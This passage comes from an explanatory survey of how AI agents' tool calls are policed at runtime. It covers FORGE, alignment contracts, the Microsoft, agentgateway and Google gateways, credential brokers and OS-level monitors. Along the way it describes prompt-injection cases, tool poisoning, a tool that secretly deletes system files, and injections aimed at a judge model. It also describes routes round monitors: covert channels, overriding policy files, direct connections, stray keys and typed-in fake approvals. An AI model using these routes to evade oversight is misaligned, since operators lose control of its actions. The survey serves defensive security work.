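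General programming languages could express these rules too, but a program in such a language may never finish. The kind of Datalog program FORGE uses always finishes and always gives the same verdict on the same facts, and its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. Datalog can also call outside functions, such as a classifier, but these guarantees don't cover them.

### The default, and the moment of decision

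If the assistant gained a tool for deleting files, the six rules would derive neither Allow nor Deny for it, and FORGE would refuse every deletion. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. A policy writer can undo the default with one rule that allows everything, and a policy written mostly as prohibitions needs such a rule to be usable.

When the agent asks to send an email, its call goes to a FORGE wrapper that replaces the framework's usual function for running tools. The wrapper holds the call and sends the monitor the tool's name, its arguments and the requester's credential. The monitor verifies the credential itself, because a compromised agent program could give a false name.

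With several agents at work, the graph might lag behind events, so FORGE numbers every addition to it. The monitor waits until its copy includes everything the action depends on before evaluating the rules. If it allows the action, the wrapper runs the mail tool. If it refuses, the agent receives what looks like an ordinary tool error, with the reason and often a suggestion. Other agents keep working in the meantime.

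### What the theorem promises

Palumbo and colleagues prove that FORGE's verdict on each action is the one the policy would give to someone who knew every relevant fact. It follows that no action forbidden by the policy ever runs, even if the agents are hostile and the tools return malicious text. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- FORGE intercepts every action. An agent whose code writes directly to a network socket escapes it, because FORGE has not modified that route.
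- The recorded facts are true, and none that matter to the policy are missing. If the link from the second reply to the supplier's file were missing from the simplified example, FORGE would send the email. A function that starts several tasks at once can cause such a gap, because the monitor may decide before all the links have arrived.
- The policy says what its author meant. The theorem takes the policy as given.

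The proof is short because the same rules applied to the same relevant facts always give the same answer. The theorem is useful mainly as a guide to what an organisation should check in its own installation.

The condition about true facts is also weaker than it seems, because a fact can mean simply that a classifier returned "yes". In a trial with OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, a manager's agent asked Alex's agent whether Alex was free that week. One of FORGE's rules had a language model check whether the answer gave reasons for Alex's absences. The first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch, so FORGE refused to deliver it. The second listed only the times when Alex was busy or free. If the model had missed a cleverly worded reference to the doctor, the manager would have learned about the appointments even though every condition of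 the theorem still held. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such a miss is a privacy breach, and that nobody has measured how often it would happen under attack.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also turns an agent's history into a Datalog program, but accounts for uncertainty by giving each basic fact a probability and carrying those probabilities through the rules.

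### A similar theorem for agents that attack on purpose

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a related result for agents that test a client's systems by attacking them. Refusing all attacks would make such an agent useless, so its contract has to specify which attacks the client has authorised. The paper's example contract lets the agent test every subdomain of example.com with at most 10,000 requests. The agent may only fetch pages or their headers, may not touch local files or start programs, and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

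The monitor checks that each attempted action has a permitted target, is of an allowed type and not a forbidden one, stays within the remaining budget, and sends any declared findings to a permitted place. In the example, a page inside the permitted domain redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the first request but refuses the one that follows the redirect, because the new address is in a different domain.

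The theorem covers any finite sequence of attempted actions, whatever produced it. If the monitor removes the actions it refuses, the remaining actions satisfy the contract, because an empty history satisfies it and each new action must pass a check against the existing history before joining it. The proof checker Lean has verified this argument, whereas Palumbo and colleagues sketch theirs on paper.

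Lean cannot verify that an installed monitor sees every action, so David and colleagues state it as a separate assumption. Whether the assumption holds depends on where the monitor runs. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect an encrypted connection to a web server but not whether the agent is fetching a page or submitting a form, so it could not enforce the example contract.

A contract uses history only to add up totals such as the number of requests. For disclosures, the monitor checks the current action's declaration, so another component must work out whether an email contains something the agent read ten steps earlier. FORGE uses its graph to work this out. The contract's description of a web request leaves out the request's content and the path in the web address. An agent could therefore hide a finding in a permitted request to a permitted server, and if an attacker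 controls that server, the finding leaks without breaking the contract. David and colleagues place such channels outside their guarantee, and they report no experiments.

They also show why a monitor has to check actions as they happen. No program can decide for every possible tool whether the tool will ever attempt something forbidden, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

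### Injections, customers and approvals

Palumbo and colleagues ran the case of the supplier's file five times with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. When the model had only a written instruction against leaking data, it sent the merger plans to the attacker every time. With FORGE and a policy like the one above, it tried to email outsiders six times and failed each time. A policy modelled on military clearances also stopped every attack. It forbids reading files above one's own clearance and writing to anyone with a lower one. The assistant still summarised a quarterly report and emailed it to a colleague in all five trials. The test shows that the mechanism works, but with only one attack and one weak model, it can't show how FORGE would fare against varied attacks.

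The customer-service test used τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for something and the agent must follow the company's rules. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five trials of each task. Their prompts included the rules only in the runs without FORGE. In the runs with FORGE, the agents learned of a rule only when it blocked them.

| Domain | Successful trials, rules in the prompt | Successful trials, FORGE |
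|---|---|---|
| Airline | 17 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Shop | 35 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

Of the 38 failures without FORGE, 25 came from two airline tasks in which the customer had no valid reason to cancel. Some customers relabelled an accidental booking as a change of plans, and others kept insisting until the agent gave in. Repeated insistence does not change the result of a rule that checks the whole conversation.

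Palumbo and colleagues attribute both remaining failures to poor reasoning by the model. But in one, the agent charged the wrong payment method. The shop's policy has a rule about payment methods, so that failure could equally count as a gap in the policy. The table covers only six tasks, chosen to represent different kinds of violation, so the improvement on everyday requests may be smaller. A later version of the paper extends the design to all 164 airline and shop tasks and leaves the written rules in both groups' prompts.

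A third experiment tested approvals among several agents. It used MALADE, a system of five kinds of agent that judges whether a class of drugs causes or prevents a medical outcome. Only one of them may query the FDA's database, and it must first get a supervisor's approval for the current session. The agents, running on GPT-4.1, answered three questions five times each. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised queries and broke the rule in all 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE. But the approval was a formality, because FORGE's refusal instructed the agent to keep calling the registration tool until it got approval. The experiment therefore tested whether the steps happened in the right order, not whether a supervisor would have stopped a bad request.

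The checks are fast. On a 14-core Apple laptop chip, the median decision took less than a millisecond, including the round trip between the agent and the monitor, and the monitor could make tens of thousands of decisions per second. Refusals add more time, because the model has to read the error and try again. Airline tasks took 38 per cent longer with FORGE, and shop tasks took 19 per cent longer. MALADE's average trial time rose from 72.5 to 95.4 seconds in one version of the experiment and from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds in a later one.

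### When everything becomes restricted

In the worked example, every reply after the assistant reads the supplier's file is treated as tainted, and every reply after it reads the merger plans is treated as secret. The assistant then can't email any outsider for the rest of the conversation, even to confirm a lunch. Costa and colleagues describe this way of labelling a model's output as sound but possibly too conservative. It accounts for everything in the model's input but also restricts many harmless actions, an effect researchers call label creep.

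Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, varied the structure of agent systems and measured how far labels spread. The system's size and how it divided tools among its agents made a substantial difference, and some structural features had rank correlations of up to 0.96 with the loss of usefulness. But no design prevented the loss completely, because labels only accumulate. Gregory and colleagues conclude that, in addition to careful design, systems need a way to remove labels.

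Removing a label safely requires knowing what influenced a model's output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that tries to infer this. In 140 scenarios where no data flowed from the source to the action, FIDES wrongly reported a flow in 94, and NeuroTaint in one. But in 14 other scenarios, where several sources covered similar topics, NeuroTaint reported a false flow in all 14, and FIDES in nine.

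*Sightline* (2026) reads the model's inputs and output and keeps labels only from the inputs that appear to have contributed to the output. With an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels. It missed a contributing input in 3.9 per cent of episodes, close to the 5 per cent its designers chose to tolerate. None of these misses let an attack past the policy in the test, but a statistical estimate of influence can't support a theorem that assumes every link is present.

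Another approach, which Costa and colleagues cite from earlier work, finds the messages that influenced a reply and has the model write the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply cannot contain anything from the messages left out, so it can safely carry fewer labels. This approach requires a second call to the model.

FORGE can avoid much of the problem by checking where each part of an action came from. Under its provenance policy, an agent that has read an untrusted document may still send an email if the user named the recipient. The user must also have asked for that kind of action, so an injected instruction to delete a file fails when the user asked only for a summary.

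Some requests name their target only indirectly. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name appears in a listing, not in the request. The policy therefore works out the largest file from the listing itself and compares it with the agent's choice. This check alone still let an agent delete the file, list the folder again and delete the new largest file. A further rule now refuses the deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing so far.

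Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare this policy with the one from FIDES, running GPT-4o through all 949 attacks five times. In the runs below, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. That reminder alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded against an unprotected agent from 25.2 to 14.1 per cent.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks solved | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks scored as successful |
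|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Most of the remaining successes were attempts that the monitor had blocked but AgentDojo still counted. Without these, the rates fall to 0.3 per cent for FIDES's policy and 0.2 per cent for FORGE's. The other successful attacks all made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which a monitor on tool calls does not check.

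The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it tests that system's policy on an ordinary agent, without the step in which FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. FORGE's policy also contains rules and exceptions that fit AgentDojo's tasks closely. In some runs without the reminder, the agent still booked an attacker's expensive hotel, because the user had asked for a hotel on the same dates and no rule checked the user's price limit. Other kinds of work would probably expose more such gaps, and someone would have to write a rule for each.

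### From a written rule to a formal one

Most organisations keep their rules in ordinary language. The airline and shop policies in τ²-bench are each hundreds of lines long in English, and FORGE's versions have dozens of Datalog rules. Palumbo and colleagues built a translator so that people who don't know Datalog could produce policies in it.

A language model translates the English text into Datalog rules, and the system checks the translation. The model first splits the text into numbered requirements, and every rule must name the requirement it came from, which exposes any requirements the model missed or rules it invented. A model then describes each rule in English without seeing the original text, and the system compares that description with the requirement. The system also checks assumptions about the software, since a rule that looks for the wrong field name would never apply and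 would cause no error.

Finally, the system records an agent working with no policy in force. A language model reads the English policy and judges each action the agent attempted. The translator revises its rules until they give the same verdicts as the model, or until someone finds that the model was wrong.

To test the translator, Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline policy five times, using recordings from ten tasks. They then ran each translation five times on each of three other tasks. A hand-written policy succeeded in all 15 trials. Two of the translations matched it, and the others succeeded in 14, 13 and 10. Five translations from an earlier version of the system did slightly worse on average, and the worst succeeded in 8 trials.

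Seven of the eight failures in the newer set came from one task, in which the translated policy blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline accepts several grounds for cancelling, such as a business-class ticket or a booking made within the last 24 hours. The customer's reason matters only when the ground is travel insurance. The faulty translations required an acceptable reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it.

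Every translation had agreed with the judge on every recorded action, so the checks gave no warning. The recordings contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge had called all three violations, so a rule against all cancellations would also have agreed with the judge. More recordings would catch more mistakes, but no finite set covers everything customers might ask for. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so they could misread a sentence in the same way.

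A high score does not show that a policy is faithful either. The hand-written airline policy requires the customer to confirm any change to a booking, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation. A customer's yes to a new booking could therefore also count as confirmation for cancelling an old one. This policy passed every trial, while the stricter rule about the latest message failed some. Neither expresses the natural meaning of the requirement, that the customer agreed to this particular change.

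Proving a translation correct requires a precise statement of what the English means, and producing that statement is the translation task itself. David and colleagues give the example of "all subdomains of example.com", which doesn't settle whether the agent may test a subdomain that another company hosts, or follow a redirect to a different domain, so someone at the client has to decide. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that systems generate policies together with formal proofs, but lists checking the policies against people's intentions as an unsolved research problem.

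A policy is still easier to check in Datalog than in a prompt. FORGE's tools can find rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect. They can also list the combinations of conditions under which the policy would allow a given action. No method can do this analysis exactly for every recursive policy, so the tools treat the recursive parts as symbols with no definition. For the faulty translations, every entry in the list of conditions for cancelling would have included an acceptable reason or a fresh confirmation. An airline employee who knew the rules could have spotted the mistake from that list without reading any Datalog.

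## Gateways for model and tool traffic: Microsoft, agentgateway and Google

CaMeL requires an agent built around its interpreter, and FORGE depends on a full record of what influenced each action. Products that companies can install today are easier to adopt. Many are gateways, which are proxy servers between agents and the models or tools they use. A gateway can read, change or refuse whatever passes through it, and one gateway can serve agents from many developers.

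### What MCP leaves open

Agents increasingly find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent connects to a tool server and receives a list of definitions, each with a tool's name, description and parameters. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the parameters. The agent then sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

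MCP fixes the format of these messages, so any agent can work with any tool server. But as Microsoft points out, the protocol defines no point for checking whether this agent may call this tool, with these arguments, at this time. A server can run its own checks, but it doesn't have to.

Anyone can host a tool server, and its tool definitions go straight into the model's input. A hostile server can therefore hide instructions in the description of a harmless-looking tool, an attack known as tool poisoning. Another server might offer a tool whose name differs by one letter from that of a trusted tool. MCP also has no circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops calls to a failing service, so an agent that keeps retrying can bring down other systems that depend on that service.

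Microsoft tested how well safety instructions in the prompt protect an agent on their own, using 45 attacks and 15 valid requests. The violation rate was 26.67 per cent, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four attacks. That would be 12 of the 45. The test was small, and Microsoft was promoting its own remedy, but the result fits the other evidence that advisory measures fail too often to serve as a boundary.

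### One tool call through a gateway

A gateway can limit an agent before it calls any tool. When the agent asks which tools exist, the gateway collects the lists from the servers behind it and removes every tool the agent may not use. The invoice agent would see a file search tool and a mail tool, but no tool for deleting files. A model is unlikely to request a tool missing from its list, but an injected instruction can include the name of a hidden tool, so the gateway must also block calls to hidden tools.

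Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit scans the remaining definitions for hidden instructions and lookalike names. A server could also offer a harmless definition at first and change it later. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor that stores a hash of a tool's parameter list when the agent first uses the tool. If the list later changes, the monitor refuses the call.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe what can happen next. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, but an injection leads the agent to request a database command that lists all users and then deletes the audit log. An add-on in the agent's program intercepts the call, sends its contents to the AEGIS gateway and pauses the agent. The gateway then works in three stages:

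1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker can bury a command inside layers of structured data. If it cannot unpack everything, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for dangers such as database injection, shell commands, password files and leaks of personal data. The contents of a call count for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous command does not pass just because the tool has a harmless name.
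3. It checks the call against the organisation's policies, which describe the arguments that each tool may receive.

The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. While a call is held, the agent waits, and the reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the reasons for suspicion. AEGIS signs a record of each decision and links it to the previous record by a hash, as Fatmi's layer does.

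AEGIS also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute. The limit slows an agent stuck in a loop and reduces the damage from an attack that the other checks miss, but it applies equally to harmful and harmless calls.

Tool results return by the same route. Microsoft's toolkit inspects them for hostile instructions and leaked data before passing them to the agent.

### Forty-eight attacks and five hundred harmless calls

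AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test, including commands buried 9, 20 and 50 levels deep. Yuan and colleagues assembled these attacks from published techniques, and most of the scanner's patterns cover the same kinds of attack. The test therefore shows that the scanner recognises attacks its designers expected. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the scanner could block them all and still have a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent.

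An attacker who knows the patterns can also look for wording that matches none of them. For prompt injection, AEGIS searches for phrases such as commands to ignore or forget earlier instructions. David C of the NCSC warned against this kind of filter. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants.

The gateway wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. All six were database queries that used "or", for example to find records that meet either of two conditions. Attackers also use "or" to trick databases. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, an agent making 200 calls a day would have two or three wrongly flagged, and one that mainly queries databases would probably have more. An administrator can make an exception for a particular tool, but the gateway then checks less strictly for attacks through that tool.

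Across 1,000 calls, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were below 23.1 milliseconds. The gateway ran locally, and a remote one would add network delay. A more serious limitation is that AEGIS intercepts only calls made through software it has modified, so an agent that contacts a tool directly avoids all three stages.

### Microsoft: rules in the agent's own process

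Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as open-source software that a developer adds with one installation command and a few lines of configuration. Its adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks intercept each tool call inside the agent's program and apply fixed rules. By Microsoft's own measurements, this typically takes less than a millisecond.

Microsoft's draft specification *Agent OS Policy Engine* (May 2026) sets out the standard checks. The adapter refuses a call if the policy requires human approval, if the tool is not on the list of allowed tools, if the arguments contain blocked text, or if the agent has used up its calls (ten per request by default). These checks are predictable but crude. For example, blocking the word "password" would stop an email reminding staff to change their passwords, but not a message that contains an actual password without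 using the word.

The defaults reverse Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle. The engine allows any call that no rule matches, and it allows every call if no policy is loaded. An empty list of allowed tools permits every tool. A condition that refers to a missing field never matches, so a spelling mistake in a prohibition can disable it without raising an error, and the forbidden call goes through by default. An organisation can avoid this by setting the default to "deny".

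The engine refuses a call when an unexpected error occurs during a check. The draft is less clear about external policy engines, which an organisation can connect to handle more complex rules. One section requires the toolkit to skip an external engine that returns an error, and to use the default if they all do. Another requires it to refuse the call if an error occurs while communicating with an external engine. If the default is left at "allow", the first rule could let through a call that the second would refuse.

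Policies can also sit in different folders, with general rules at the top and more specific ones below. The draft states that a lower policy can never override a prohibition from above, yet it also lets a lower policy declare that it inherits nothing, which drops every rule above it. An agent that can write a policy file into its own project folder might escape those rules this way, so agents must not have write access to policy files.

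*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an online guide to the project, says that the rules run in the Python layer around the agent, not in the operating system's kernel, and that the project recommends running agents in separate containers. If an agent can run its own code in the same process, it may be able to change the check or call a tool without going through it. The toolkit then fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

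Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists two further gaps. The toolkit does not detect when individually permitted calls combine to do harm, so it could let an agent read payroll data and then email it out. It also does not detect prompt injections that corrupt the agent's reasoning. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that the toolkit catches hostile instructions in tool results. Presumably the toolkit catches some of these instructions and misses others, which then influence the model.

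### agentgateway: a separate proxy

The Linux Foundation's agentgateway is a standalone open-source proxy. It carries ordinary web requests, calls to language models, MCP traffic and messages between agents. On Kubernetes, a control plane directs the proxy, much as a controller directed the switches in Ethane.

The proxy runs outside the agent's process, so code inside that process cannot rewrite the proxy's rules. The proxy also doesn't need an adapter for each framework, because it handles network messages rather than the agent's internal functions. Since it carries both model and tool traffic, an organisation can count spending, limit requests and keep a log in one place.

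The separation has drawbacks, though. If an agent deletes a file with a function in its own program, no message crosses the network, so the proxy can't check the action. A proxy also has to read the contents of messages to check them, so it needs access to traffic that would otherwise be encrypted all the way to the tool. And it governs only the traffic that reaches it, so an organisation must close the other network routes, as in the Kubernetes arrangement described in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, or make them useless without the gateway's keys.

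AEGIS combines the two approaches. It intercepts calls inside the agent's program but decides on them in a separate server, so the decision is harder to tamper with than the interception.

### Google: a language model as judge

Google's Agent Gateway is also separate from the agent. Unlike Microsoft's toolkit, it denies by default, refusing any request from or to something missing from a registry. Google automatically registers its own tool servers and the agents hosted on its Agent Runtime service, but administrators must register custom tool servers and the addresses of other Google services themselves. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives the example of a mortgage assistant that uses a document store, company email and an income-verification service. The gateway checks the assistant's identity against separate permissions for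 each tool.

In November 2026, Google offered a preview of an additional check called semantic governance policies. An administrator writes rules in plain English, and a language model judges each tool call against them. According to Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview*, the agent sends its request to its model through the gateway. When the model's reply contains a proposed tool call, the gateway holds the reply and uses the agent's identity to find the relevant rules. It sends these rules, the proposed call and the chat history to a policy engine. The judge model then decides whether the call obeys the rules and whether it matches what the user asked for.

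If the call passes both checks, the agent receives the reply unchanged. If it fails either, the engine replaces the call with a denial message. The policy engine makes the decision, and the gateway enforces it.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent has one rule, which is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until they are officially announced. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for it.

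That last verdict depends on comparing the deletion with the meaning of the user's request, which a judge model can do. A fixed rule can forbid all deletions, but it has no general way to make that comparison. Rules in plain English are also easier to write than Datalog, and an administrator can change them without altering the agent.

The check requires a second model call. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a verdict on one refund used 1,859 tokens, 1,816 of them input. The judge's input also includes the chat history, so verdicts late in a long conversation are likely to use more tokens.

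The configuration also determines which calls the judge receives. Google's sample setup fails closed, so the gateway refuses a request if it cannot reach the policy engine. But the gateway consults the engine only for requests to model services whose web paths appear in a rule. Requests to other services bypass the engine, so failing closed does not block them. The engine also cannot evaluate streamed replies, which a model sends piece by piece. In dry-run mode, which Google recommends for testing, the engine records its verdicts but blocks nothing until an administrator turns enforcement on.

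| Product | Where the check runs | Main basis for a verdict | A gap the operator must close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | In the agent's process | Fixed rules | Code in the same process can interfere |
| agentgateway | In a separate proxy | Rules applied to network traffic | The agent may have another route or its own keys |
| Google's semantic policies | In a policy engine behind a gateway | A language model's judgement | Some model traffic may never reach the engine |

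### A binding verdict from an unreliable judge

With enforcement on, an agent cannot override Google's judge, because a denied call never reaches the agent's program, which would otherwise run it. The verdict is therefore binding by the test for enforced measures, though it may be wrong.

Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. The same call could pass once and fail another time. The judge also works only from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so Sehrawat advises administrators to put any facts a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings announcement, into the agent's instructions. If someone enters the wrong date, the judge may apply the rule to the wrong period.

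An example that Google Cloud's *best practices* page presents as correct behaviour shows a more serious weakness. A rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. A user asks the agent to start a $50,000 campaign, and the judge denies the call because the conversation contains no approval. The judge allows the campaign after the user writes that a vice-president reviewed and approved the budget, and gives that person's email address.

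The judge confirmed only that the conversation contained a claim of the vice-president's approval, which any user can type, and nobody asked the vice-president. The customers in the τ²-bench test who relabelled an accidental booking as a change of plans relied on a similar weakness. A stronger control would check for a record in an approval system that neither the user nor the agent can edit, as FORGE checked for a completed security scan.

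Attackers may be able to influence the judge too. It reads the chat history, which may include text from outsiders if the agent quotes an email or a web page. An attacker could then write an injection that leads the agent to propose an action and the judge to accept it. The intent check makes this harder but does not rule it out.

Google advises administrators to write exact limits, such as "$50", because a language model handles them better than words like "reasonable". But an ordinary rule can compare a refund with $50 correctly every time, with very little computation. A sensible arrangement would use fixed rules for amounts, addresses and approval records, and the language model for questions of meaning. Google likewise presents the semantic policies as an addition to access permissions, rate limits and network security.

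The error rate of such a judge depends on the model and the task, so an organisation needs to measure it on its own work, including with attacks written to fool the judge.

### Who holds the keys

If the invoice agent has the mail server's password in its settings, it can connect to the server directly and send an email that the gateway has refused. If only the gateway has the password, the server rejects the agent's direct connection, so the agent can't bypass the refusal. Security engineers call this arrangement credential custody.

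He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply it to agents that manage cloud systems. In their example, an agent wants to open port 443 in a firewall for a new service. The agent has no key that can change the firewall, so it has to go through the following steps:

1. The agent proposes the exact change, including the firewall, the port and the range of addresses.
2. A separate admission service checks the proposal against the organisation's policy. If the service approves, it signs a certificate for that one change.
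3. The agent sends the request and the certificate to the broker. The broker checks the signature and the expiry date, and confirms that the request matches the certificate in every detail.
4. The broker checks that the policy is still current, that nobody has revoked the approval or used the certificate before, and that the firewall has not changed in the meantime.
5. The broker obtains a short-lived key limited to this kind of change on this firewall, makes the change and records the outcome.

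Cloud providers' permission systems cannot always express a limit as narrow as "port 443 only". When they cannot, the broker's proxy checks the port before forwarding the request. If neither the cloud nor the proxy can enforce a limit, the broker does not obtain a key.

He and Yu prove that an agent can change a production system only with a valid, matching certificate. The proof assumes that no agent holds a key of its own and that the target systems reject changes from anyone but the broker. Their design for Amazon's cloud includes an organisation-wide rule that blocks high-risk changes from anyone but the broker. On Kubernetes, agents' accounts may read and propose changes, but may not create, update or delete protected resources. People still have separate emergency access, which the proof does not cover.

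These conditions are difficult to meet in an existing company. Old scripts, developers' laptops and forgotten service accounts may hold keys that an agent could find and use to bypass the broker. He and Yu acknowledge that removing this standing access is operationally complex.

In their tests, the broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. Most of this delay came from checking the system's current state and obtaining the key. The delay matters little for occasional firewall changes. But Amazon's key service limited the broker to about 240 changes per second, and revoking an approval took up to 5.2 seconds to have full effect.

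The broker also rejected every request in tests of nine kinds of fault, including altered requests, reused certificates and outdated policies, with 1,000 cases of each kind. He and Yu designed each case to fail a particular check, so the results show that those checks work, but cannot show that a real organisation has found every stray key.

Checking for changes in the target system can also block harmless work. With zero tolerance for changes, the broker refused 4.2 per cent of requests in a simulated workload, and even a new description or tag on a firewall caused a refusal. Amazon's short-lived keys last at least 15 minutes, so a thief could use one for that long, though only within its narrow scope.

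### The confused deputy

A gateway that holds credentials concentrates authority in one place, which creates the danger Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared computer. It had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

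The operating system had checked the access, as complete mediation requires, but against the compiler's permissions rather than those of the user who made the request. The compiler had authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file.

A gateway with one powerful database key can repeat this mistake. A research agent with no right to see salaries might request the payroll table, and the database would return it because it accepts the gateway's key. To prevent this, the gateway has to check each request against the permissions of the agent that made it and of the user behind that agent, rather than those of its own key.

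Permissions for each tool, as in Google's mortgage example, solve part of the problem. They let the assistant use the income-verification service but do not limit whose income it can look up. While handling one customer's application, the assistant could access another customer's records unless the gateway or the service also checks which customer the request concerns.

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file along with its name, and the compiler would use that ticket to write to the file. Since the user had no ticket for the billing file, the trick would fail. The short-lived keys described by He and Yu work similarly, because each one covers a single approved change and none of the broker's other authority.

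The admission service can still make a mistake. It relies partly on several validators that judge what a proposal means, and He and Yu accept that individual validators may be biased or compromised. If the service certifies a harmful change, the broker will carry it out. The certificate stops an agent from swapping one change for another, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can make a harmful proposal look routine enough to be certified.

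### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can reveal information, such as the existence of a protected record. Systems that track only the data returned by successful calls miss this, because a refused call returns no data.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor accounts for this by recording refusals. Like FORGE, it keeps a graph of what may have influenced each action. It adds each refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next tool call. Nobody outside the model can tell whether the refusal influenced that call, so the monitor treats it as an influence and blocks the call.

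This approach is bound to stop harmless work. If an agent tries a forbidden file and then turns to a permitted one, it has done what its operator would want, yet the monitor could refuse the second call too. Taken literally, the published procedure would refuse every later call in the session, because each refusal marks the next call. Chinaei also acknowledges that the monitor can miss a leak when information from a refusal passes through several steps first. This implies that the rule is narrower in practice than the published procedure suggests.

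The monitor blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's tests, including one that involved a refusal. A simpler version without the graph missed all three. Chinaei built each case by hand to demonstrate one feature of the graph and did not measure how often the monitor blocks harmless calls.

A simpler precaution is to make refusals less informative. A gateway can give the same answer whether a record is forbidden or does not exist, and Google lets administrators replace the judge's explanation with a fixed message. But vague refusals make the agent less useful, because it can't explain the problem to the user or correct a mistake. In the FORGE trial with a coding assistant, the refusal led the agent to run the missing security scan. Detailed reasons are therefore reasonable for rules that everyone may know, and a fixed message is safer where the reason would reveal something about protected data.

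### When the gateway's own software is compromised

An attacker who takes over a gateway can do more damage than one who takes over a single agent and gains only that agent's permissions. The attacker can read the gateway's traffic and approve forbidden requests, and may also gain the keys to every tool and model behind it and alter the log.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway and programming library that gives software a single interface to many companies' models, so it often runs on machines that hold API keys for several of those companies. The malicious versions contained code to collect credentials from the machines that installed them.

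In an attack of this kind, the hostile code arrives in software the organisation trusts and runs with that software's access, so it does not have to defeat any policy. Microsoft's toolkit also comes from public package repositories, as do many of the components any gateway depends on. Any of this software that runs where the keys are is part of the trusted computing base.

Anderson required that a monitor be small. Chinaei's prototype has about 910 lines of enforcement code and He and Yu's broker has about 4,200, so a careful team could read either in full. But the broker also depends on a database, the cloud provider's permission system, a revocation service and the keys that sign its certificates. He and Yu's proof assumes that all of these are sound.

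Organisations can reduce the risk by installing only exact versions that they have checked, and by delaying automatic updates until others have had time to find problems. They can also keep long-lived keys in a separate service that gives the gateway only short-lived keys with narrow permissions. An attacker inside the gateway could still misuse it during the intrusion, but any stolen keys would soon expire. Using separate gateways for payments, email and source code would limit the damage further, because a theft from one would not expose the others' keys.

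## Kairos and AgentBouncer: mediation at the operating system boundary

A gateway that approves a tool call approves only what the call declares, but the tool is a program that can do anything the operating system allows once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) demonstrates this with a tool called `validate_patch`. Its description says it checks that a proposed code change is well formed and fits the project. The tool does this, then silently deletes `/etc/gshadow`, the file in which Linux stores the passwords and administrators of user groups. The call and its result both look harmless, so checking either one would not reveal the deletion.

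To delete a file, start another program or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor at the system call level would receive a request to remove `/etc/gshadow`, whichever tool or script made it.

That monitor would have little information about what a request is for. Installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to an address on port 443. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a semantic gap, and compares it to the way an operating system can control which folders a browser writes to but not which cookies it sends to which site. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues that neither kind of check closes the gap alone.

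Current coding agents mostly rely on the higher level. Li and colleagues found that access checks belong to individual tools rather than to the process that runs them. The identifier an agent keeps for a running task also refers to a wrapper around the process, not the process.

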